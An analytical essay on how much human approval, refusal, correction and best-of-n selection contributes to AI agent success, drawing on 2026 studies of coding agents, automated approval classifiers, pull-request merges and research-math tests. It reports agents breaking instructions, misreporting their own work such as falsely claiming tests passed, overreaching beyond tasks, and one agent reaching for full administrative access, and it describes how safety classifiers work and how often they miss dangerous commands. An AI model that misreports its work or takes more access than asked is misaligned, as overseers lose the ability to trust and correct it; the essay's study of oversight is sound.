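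Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of mistake in people who don't work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 required by the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. A reviewer with these rates would bring the success rate on the 50-step task to 33%. That estimate treats overreach as error, but some of what Yan counts as missed overreach was probably help that people were glad to have. Of the 34, 30 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, while only seven allowed it to post publicly that they were traveling.

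Agents are much more likely to make an error right after another error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied more than 2,500 agent trajectories from software and computer-use tasks, with step-by-step labels, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer-use tasks. After a wrong step, these rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. An earlier paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), estimated that between a fifth and a half of failures on three agent benchmarks involved a similar pattern, in which agents built on their own mistakes.

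In the example, a single uncaught error already makes the task fail, so this dependence matters only if it affects what the agent proposes after a refusal. The refused step never ran, but the mistaken idea behind it may still be in the agent's context. If half of the proposals that follow a refusal are wrong, the success rate falls from 59% to 43%. If the agent repeats the same wrong proposal until the person misses it, the success rate is 7.7%, the same as without review.

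Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the origin of each failure. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to rescue 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so retrying the same step would seldom have helped.

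Agents do, however, recover from many errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in web and desktop tasks and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, but completing the whole task is harder than undoing one error.

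If agents repair half of their uncaught errors, the agent in the example succeeds 28% of the time alone and 77% with the reviewer. She then multiplies its success rate by less than three, rather than by nearly eight. A reviewer's contribution should shrink most where the environment exposes mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered in 72% of software runs, compared with 19% of computer-use runs. In software, a failing test or an error message often shows where the problem is. A programmer who approves each step may therefore add less than an equally attentive person supervising an agent that fills in web forms.

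### Refusing and correcting

An agent learns very little from a refusal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on how robots can learn what people want, treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person who can only answer yes or no has two options, so the answer carries at most one bit on average. If the person can write an instruction instead, they choose among all the instructions that would make sense in that situation, and a choice among 1,000 of them can carry about ten bits.

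The practical difference between refusing and correcting is often greater than ten to one. Suppose an agent finds 1,000 plans equally plausible and only one of them works. Each refusal eliminates one plan, so the agent will propose about 500 plans on average before it reaches the right one, even if it never repeats itself. A person can end the search by naming the right plan in one sentence, and can also name a plan that the agent would never have proposed.

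A person who writes a correction is therefore instructing the agent as well as selecting among its actions. This matters most for failures like the 56 runs with faulty plans in the study by Wang and colleagues. A refusal alone might have prompted some of those agents to reconsider, but giving them a better plan would have been more reliable.

Correcting a step is also harder than refusing it, because the person has to know what would be right as well as see that the step is wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that language can convey a lot of information per evaluation, while corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill.

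Some products separate approving an action from correcting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One is a simple confirmation for straightforward actions. The other, "return of control", lets the person change an action's details or add context before it runs.

People who use coding agents seem to correct them a good deal. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study, which found that users most often interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to supply missing technical context or corrections. This was the reason for 32% of interruptions. Sensemaker's *coding agents reward expertise* reports other Anthropic research, which found that users make about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) and Claude makes about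 80% of execution decisions (how to do it). If so, many of the plans that agents persistently carry out came from their users.

A bare refusal is also ambiguous, because the agent has to guess whether the person meant "don't run this command" or "don't solve the problem this way". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. One had refused several requests, after which the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the boundary. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users a separate way to rule out a whole approach.

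### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That is log₂(1/0.93), or about 0.1 bits of selection per prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, or about 0.04 bits. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is 0.7 bits per plan, as much selection as sixteen permission prompts at the 97% rate.

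Small amounts add up over a long session. A hundred prompts at a 93% approval rate come to about ten bits, but this is an upper limit, as it is for whole runs.

You can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people are reviewing carefully. The careful reviewer of the 50-step task approves 96% of proposals, because most of them are right, and raises success to 59%. Someone who refused 4% of proposals at random would have the same approval rate but leave success at 7.7%. So an approval rate of 93% or 97% could come from excellent reviewing of a good agent or from hardly any reviewing.

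There is plenty of evidence for the less flattering explanation, *approval fatigue*, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. But 76.6% also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and it is sensible to skim harmless requests to save attention for dangerous ones.

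Approval prompts can also be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear how the action would affect the files, so even an attentive user would have had trouble judging it.

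*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring scrutiny directly by planting known errors and counting how many people notice them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

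A reviewer who caught 13.6% of ordinary errors would raise success on the 50-step task from 7.7% to 11%. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. The company that ran the study also wanted to replace manual approval. Still, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain a result this low.

The people in Yan's study did far better than the paid testers, blocking 59.6% of overreach. Their only task was to judge actions described in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. The paid testers were busy with a programming task and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real users of coding agents are more like the testers, because dangers are rare and the prompts interrupt other work.

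Asking for more approvals can make oversight worse if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. In the 50-step task, a little fatigue is enough to have this effect. Checking every ten steps gives 53% success with seven reviews. If answering 52 separate prompts lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to below 76%, checking every ten steps would work better.

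Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more careful, though. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules to allow four kinds of action, forbid them or ask each time. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were to ask. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% among people who approved every action. They may have felt that the rules had already protected them, but this is only a guess, because the groups did not see exactly the same prompts.

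Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. The same caution applies to training, because a developer who rewards an agent for every approved action will reward some actions that users approved out of fatigue.

### Handing approval to software

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automated checks that can take the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on March 24, and the feature became available to all users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans unless the user had chosen another setting. In late October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

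In auto mode, the scaffold lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a separate call to a language model that decides whether to allow them. A quick first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The classifier compares each action with the user's requests and a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as irreversible deletion. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the scaffold goes back to asking the user for approval.

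Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In the later test, it caught 89% of the planted commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people can't be expected to click "OK" safely every few steps, but points out that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

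In April, OpenAI made a similar, optional change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would previously have interrupted a user for approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

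That is an approval rate of 99%, higher than that of Claude Code's human users, and fatigue can't explain it. Most of the actions were probably fine. Both companies' checks correct actions as well as select them, because a refusal comes with a reason that the agent can use in its next proposal.

The checks are meant to stop dangerous or unauthorized actions, so they let through harmless but bad ideas that a careful person would catch. They would therefore do little for success on the 50-step task unless its errors were dangerous. A user who used to review each step now mostly judges larger pieces of finished work, as in the lower rows of the table. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backward for someone who approves every action carefully. Many users weren't reading the prompts, so their approvals already provided little selection.

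### Whether the check belongs to the AI

An automated check is part of the scaffold and therefore of the AI component, just as automatic retries are. It keeps working when the user is away, and anyone can test the agent with the check in place. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's version, says that switching from human to automated review changes "who reviews" the requests but leaves the sandbox and its limits the same. So whether a refusal counts as human selection or as part of the AI can depend on whether a person or the automated check made it.

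Human judgment still shapes automated review, but it is now mostly the company's rather than the user's. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, and it tested the classifier partly on actions that its employees had refused. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents with research proposals, finds that users may have little or no control over these automated reviewers. Claude Code does let users add their own rules, so they still share in the selection to that extent.

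If human design were enough to disqualify the check, it would also disqualify the model, because developers choose the data and rewards that shape the model in training. Most people still regard a trained model's behavior as its own, so it seems more consistent to count the check as part of the AI component and to credit its designers as we would for any other part.

Testing the classical predictions, however, requires separating the agent from the rest of the AI component. In one session at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The agent had proposed taking extra power, even though the AI component as a whole took none. This doesn't show that Claude wanted power, since people also commonly choose an overly broad role as a shortcut.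 But instrumental convergence is a claim about what an agent will try to do, so to find out how often an agent reaches for more access than its task requires, researchers need to count its proposals, including those that a person or a classifier refused.

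## How much selecting the users of coding agents do

Programmers leave better records of their choices than most other people who work with agents. Version-control software stores every change they decide to keep, and some tools store the conversation that led to it. In these records, programmers throw away about a third of the code an agent leaves them, and they interrupt the agent or object to its work on about half of their prompts. The records have large gaps, because people who give up on an agent often leave no evidence of it.

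### What programmers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 589 developers and 707 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs such sessions, and had chosen to publish the logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The developers are early adopters working in the open, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, so private use inside companies may look different.

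Entire.io links each session to a *commit*, a set of changes that the developer saves to the project's history. To identify which committed lines came from the agent, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compared the file with its previous version and labeled every new line as the agent's. They then checked which of those lines remained in the commit. This works only when it is clear which session belongs to which commit, which was true of 47.7% of sessions.

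Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. People deleted 29.8% and overwrote a little under 3%, while the agents replaced about 8% before they finished. The agents typically made these replacements after a user had objected, so users were partly responsible for them. People kept 65.4% of the lines that remained after the agents' own rewriting.

Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had survived in another form, for example because the developer had moved it to another file. In 92 cases the code did not reappear, so most deletions were rejections.

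Keeping 65.4% of the lines is about 0.6 bits of selection. Multiplying that by the number of lines would not give the total, because a developer who deletes a fifty-line function makes only one decision. The survival figures also leave out the quarter of sessions in which people wrote every committed line themselves. Agents mostly explained code, debugged or handled version control in those sessions, but the figures miss any code they wrote there that the developer discarded.

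Some papers give a much lower survival rate of 44%. They cite the dataset's first release, from April 2026, which came from 205 repositories and had about a third as many sessions as the September 2026 release. The rate rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the two releases. If old and new sessions contain similar amounts of code, the rate for the new sessions alone is about 67%. Better agents could explain the increase, but so could the change in developers and tools, since Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69% at the same time.

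### Writing all the code is not working alone

In 41.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 33.9% the person and the agent both contributed, and in the remaining 25% the person wrote everything. Vibe coding has grown from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

Users were active in these sessions, so this result does not measure how often agents work on their own. In Claude Code sessions of all kinds, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back on another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The rate of pushback was about the same whether or not the agent wrote all the code. Users who vibe coded also put more effort into prompting for each line they committed.

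Pushback here means the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Some pushback is close to pure selection. One user asked for an update to a README file, interrupted when the agent began running installation commands instead, and then repeated the request word for word. Other pushback adds knowledge, as when a user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. A report that a button still doesn't work falls between the two, since the agent could often have found the problem by testing its own work.

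The figure of one half is approximate, because the prompts were labeled by a small language model whose labels for pushback matched those of human experts 79% of the time. The label also covers users who changed their minds about what they wanted, so the figure is a better measure of how much people steer agents than of how often agents fail.

Users do much of their steering early. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was presenting a finished plan, although only 0.1% of its actions are of this kind. This fits the high rate at which Claude Code users reject plans. Stopping a bad plan takes a few seconds and can save an hour of work on the wrong thing, so counting interruptions probably understates how much these users contribute.

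More of the agent's code survived in vibe-coding sessions (65.0%) than in shared ones (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in shared ones, which is some reason to suspect less scrutiny. But the two groups of projects may differ in other ways, and one rule about build settings produced a third of the scanner's findings.

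### Sessions that nobody recorded

Developers who abandon an agent's work entirely usually make no commit, and sessions without a commit never enter the dataset. This hidden selection in the data makes agents look better than they are.

Baumann and colleagues estimate how much abandoned sessions missing from the record could matter. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and would have scored zero, the true mean would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*).

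| Share of all sessions abandoned and missing | Mean success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows which row is right. A share of 20% means one missing session for every four recorded, which seems plausible. A score of zero is harsh, since people can learn something useful from an attempt they throw away. The ratings are also rough, because even the two human experts who rated a sample agreed only moderately.

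By the same calculation, if abandoned sessions contained 20% of all the code agents wrote, the survival rate would fall from 59.4% to about 48%.

The scores measure what users and agents achieved together. A session that succeeded after several corrections still counts as mostly successful, although the rating scheme lowers its score if the user had to struggle with the agent. The score of 73.2 also covers only the sessions that people thought worth saving.

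### What goes wrong and who repairs it

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the content of the complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The others come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and mostly took place in code editors.

Tang and colleagues counted an episode of "misalignment" whenever a developer visibly corrected or objected to what the agent had done. A language model searched the sessions for such episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them as poorly supported. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes to be genuine. An episode can belong to several of the seven kinds.

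| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked for | 10.2% |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% |

Faulty code is only fourth on this list. These developers' input was mostly insistence on what they wanted, which a benchmark with automatic tests would hardly measure. In 44% of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer's wishes, the developer had left out something important, so the misreading was not entirely the agent's fault.

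In 90.5% of episodes, developers lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent did something it didn't have permission to do, such as finalizing a release without confirmation. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers continuing to watch the agent. That is plausible, but sessions with a developer present can't show how much damage there would have been without one.

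Only 9.3% of the episodes reached a visible resolution within the conversation. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5% of cases, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The count includes only episodes in which a developer complained, so it leaves out mistakes that agents caught first and understates how often they correct themselves. Duan and colleagues, who looked for errors directly, found that agents resolved about half of them without help.

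The sample also leaves out developers who fix a line in their editor without telling the agent. The 91.5% therefore describes who makes the repair once a person has noticed a problem and said so. Even in this sample, agents corrected themselves more often when the computer exposed the mistake. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved cases of malformed commands, which usually produce an error message.

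Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. Misreporting particularly weakens human selection, because a user who is falsely told that all tests passed has less reason to check and so lets more wrong work through.

Problems also tended to recur across sessions. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some developers complain more than others and some projects are harder, which would produce this pattern even if nothing carried over between sessions. Either way, a fresh session on the same project is not an independent attempt, so a user who starts one will gain less than the formula for independent retries predicts.

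### When maintainers refuse an agent's work

A *pull request* is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project, which the project's maintainers either merge or close. The share they merge is a much less reliable measure of how often agents' work is accepted than it seems.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent-assisted requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the accepted requests, they merged 54.9% of the agent-assisted ones and 58.5% of the others without revision. So they merged 46% of all the agent-assisted requests unchanged, compared with 53% of the others.

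That gap of seven percentage points is modest, but the developers had already chosen which of the agent's work to submit. If a developer makes three attempts with an agent and submits the best one, the maintainers see only that attempt.

Watanabe and colleagues read the discussions of the 92 rejected agent-assisted requests and found no explanation for 64.1% of the rejections. In 12.0%, somebody had solved the problem another way. Another 5.4% existed only to trigger automatic checks, and 3.3% were too large to review. Technical faults accounted for 4.4%, or four requests.

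Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found much the same with a larger sample covering five agents and a group of human authors. Maintainers gave no reason for 69.0% of the rejected agent pull requests and 62.4% of the rejected human ones, so unexplained rejection isn't specific to agents. Bugs or broken compatibility were the stated reason for about 1% of rejections in each group. For Devin, one of the five agents, 32.1% of rejections were for inactivity. This fits a feature that lets Devin close its own stale requests, so those rejections may not have involved any human selection.

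Do agents then hardly ever fail for technical reasons? Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, give grounds for doubt. In their set of 33,596 agent pull requests, maintainers merged 71.5%. They examined 600 of the rejected ones and sorted them as follows:

- 38% had received no meaningful human attention.
- 31% were unsuitable for the project, mostly because they duplicated other work.
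- 22% had faults in the code, mostly failed builds or tests.
- 2% involved licensing problems or an agent that ignored reviewers' instructions.

The remaining requests were no longer accessible. Among the 334 with an identifiable reason, 40% had faulty code and 56% were unsuitable for the project.

The results probably differ because Watanabe, Nakashima and their colleagues relied on what people wrote in the discussion, whereas Ehsani and colleagues also counted failed automatic checks. A maintainer who sees several failed tests may well close the request without comment. The 4.4% figure is therefore probably too low, but more than half of the explained rejections still had to do with the project rather than errors in the code.

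Timing and attention also mattered in two narrower studies. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes and found that the most common reason for rejection was a loss of relevance, for example because another request had already solved the problem. Faulty implementation came second. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 12.3% of the rejected requests had closed automatically after a period of inactivity.

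A merge rate of 71.5% corresponds to about 0.5 bits of selection. This is again an upper limit, because some rejections, such as closing a good fix because a colleague finished first, don't make agents look more skillful. Some duplicates may be an exception. If a developer sets several agents to work on the same problem and merges the best result, that is best-of-n selection, and the losing pull requests appear publicly as duplicates.

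Merge rates also depend on what people ask for. Maintainers merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements. Rates for individual agents ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. The difference is not only one of skill, because people use these agents for different jobs and in different ways.

### How supervision changes with experience

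Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed Claude Code users as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

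Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still exercise selection, but over the direction of the work rather than single actions.

Both increases could have less flattering explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because users found the setting. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also do more in one turn, which leaves more to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean no change in interruptions per action.

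Task difficulty may also play a part. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, reported that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks (Anthropic, 2026). People who reach 750 sessions also differ from users in general, since those who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it by then. The Decoder concluded more cautiously from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

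I think Anthropic's account is probably right in outline, mainly because users seem to do most of their steering after the agent finishes a turn. In SWE-chat, users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. A count of interruptions misses nearly all of this steering, and users who have switched off approvals can still do plenty of it.

It is unclear how much the interruptions contribute, because only the 32% mentioned earlier supplied context or corrections. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections mid-turn about once every 35 turns.

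Claude Code use by Anthropic staff provides some evidence that agents need less help than they used to. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so more human correction can't explain the improvement. The simplest explanation is that the agent itself improved, though the staff may have become better at giving instructions.

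People also supervise complex work less closely. Among actions requested through Anthropic's *API*, which customers' software uses to access the model, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic later reported that business customers who used automated approval produced about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the keenest users adopted it first.

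### Comparing with agents that work alone

The obvious way to find out what people contribute is to compare AI work done with and without their help. Anthropic (2026) made this kind of comparison in the January edition of the Economic Index, using a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude itself rated 67% of the chat tasks and 49% of the API tasks as successful.

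Chat users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. Anthropic suggests that this back-and-forth may explain why the success rate is higher in chat (67%) than in the API records (49%). Each API record contains one input and one output, so it doesn't show any later correction. If the tasks had been the same, chat users would have had to turn about a third of the failures into successes to produce that difference.

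But the tasks differed. Computing and mathematical work made up 52% of the API records and 36% of the chats, and it is harder than average, since Claude rated software development in chats as successful only 61% of the time. If 61% holds for all the computing tasks in chats, the other chat tasks must have succeeded about 70% of the time. By this rough calculation, giving the chats the API's share of computing tasks would lower their success rate from 67% to 65.5%, which accounts for less than two of the 18 points.

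The chat tasks should have been harder, since they would have taken a person 3.1 hours on average, compared with 1.7 hours for the API tasks. Neither difference explains the gap, so human help is a serious candidate for explaining much of it. The gap could also arise because businesses choose different tasks within each category, or because some API records are single steps from the middle of a longer job, which Claude may have judged as failures because the job was unfinished.

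The same data allow a second comparison, of how success falls as tasks get longer. For API records, the fitted success rate falls to 50% at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. For chats, it falls to 50% at about 19 hours, which is an extrapolation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on fixed sets of tasks, put the 50% point at 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Anthropic's analysis.

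Corrections after the answer can't explain why the API figure is higher than METR's, because neither figure includes them. The gap must come from other differences, such as how people prepare the input, who judges success and, above all, which tasks people choose. METR assigns the tasks, while users bring tasks they expect the AI to complete. Human help probably explains much of the larger gap between 3.5 and 19 hours, since a user who checks each answer turns a long task into several short ones, which is also why frequent checking helps in the 50-step task. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because chat users also choose tasks that suit this way of working.

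The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created a stricter test of unassisted work, the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each on average. The agent carries out each project from start to finish without human correction, and its result counts only if it meets the standard a client would expect of a human professional.

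Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects at its release in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

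The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is the clearest evidence in this area of improvement in the AI component. No user could rescue a failed project in 2025 or in 2026, so better human correction can't have produced it. Some of the rise comes from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety also introduced for its July tests, but scaffolds are part of the AI component too. Fable 5.2 finished two in five of these projects, which shows that agents can succeed at long projects without people guiding them.

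Most of the gap between the 41.3% and the mean success of 73.2 in SWE-chat probably comes from the tasks and the grading, so it is not a measure of human help. The freelance projects are long and come from many fields, whereas the SWE-chat sessions are programming work that developers chose to give to an agent. The index also gives no credit for a nearly finished project, while a coding session can score 60 with an important part missing.

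The freelance projects are in one respect easier than ordinary work, because the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The users in SWE-chat often worked out what they wanted as they went along, and an agent can't follow instructions it hasn't been given yet. So even an agent that completed every project in the index might need a lot of correction from its users.

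To measure the human share directly, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the same agent with and without a person. Some have begun to turn SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with simulated users, which could make that experiment much cheaper.

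## Research mathematics with and without human selection

Mathematicians came close to running this experiment in 2026 with First Proof, a series of tests in which AI systems try to solve research problems whose solutions exist but have not yet been made public. The series has had three batches of ten problems. In February the participants ran their own systems, and some of them helped the AI. In June and October the organizers ran every system themselves and allowed no human input during a run.

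### The first batch

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, took its first ten problems from their own research, each with a human proof of about five pages or less. They published the problems on February 5, kept the proofs encrypted for about a week, and invited anyone to try the problems. AI systems were supposed to find proofs without mathematical ideas from people, but the organizers did not enforce this or formally grade the answers.

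The organizers had already tried the best public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt per problem. They chose not to rerun queries or discuss the problems with the models, although they expected that doing so would produce better answers. The models wrote confident proofs for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already.

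OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses the help the model received. People sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, and they passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they submitted the attempt they judged best out of a few. OpenAI judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It had at first counted problem 2 as well, so its reviewers had missed at least one wrong proof.

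A person who suggests a retry can greatly increase a model's chance of success without adding any mathematics. Suppose a model comes up with a promising strategy in one run in ten, and completes a proof in one in five of the runs that pursue it. Without help, the model succeeds in 2% of runs. If a person notices the strategy in a failed run and tells the model to try it again, the success rate rises to 20%, ten times the unaided rate.

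A request for clarification can also help more than it seems to, because asking about the right step requires seeing where the proof is weak. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that on problems this hard, this takes an expert.

It is impossible to tell from OpenAI's account how much the human help contributed, because the model was improving throughout. It solved problems 9 and 10 early on, problem 6 later, and problem 4 two days after that. A late attempt may have succeeded because someone suggested a good strategy or because training had improved the model.

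Feng and colleagues entered Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a mathematics agent that uses the company's Gemini models and checks its own proofs. They pasted in the problems unchanged and never intervened afterward, not even to ask about steps they didn't understand. They read the rules as allowing experts to pick the best of several solutions, but warned that this offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that seems unrelated to what the AI can do.

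They made limited use of this advantage themselves. They ran two versions of Aletheia on different Gemini models and named a preferred solution for each problem, a choice they admit drew on their own expertise. Neither version offered a solution to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. Academic mathematicians judged the rest as follows.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
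| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Fatal error | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5 |

The reported result of six therefore counts the better of two versions for each problem. Choosing between the versions by coin toss would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average. On three problems, only one of the two versions was correct, and a coin would have picked the correct one all three times with probability 1/8, so the experts' choices amounted to 3 bits of selection over the whole batch.

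Best-of-two helped less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. With success rates of 40% and 50%, independent failures would have given about seven solved problems. But both versions failed on the same four, where even an expert choosing between them could not have helped.

Software would have been a poor substitute for the experts here. Before anyone read the proofs, Feng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Deep Think rate them as correct, fixable or wrong. On problem 5, it rated the solution that misread the question as correct and the right solution as only fixable. On problem 7 it rated the right version higher, and on problem 8 it rated both correct. Someone choosing by these ratings, and at random on problem 8, would also have averaged 4.5.

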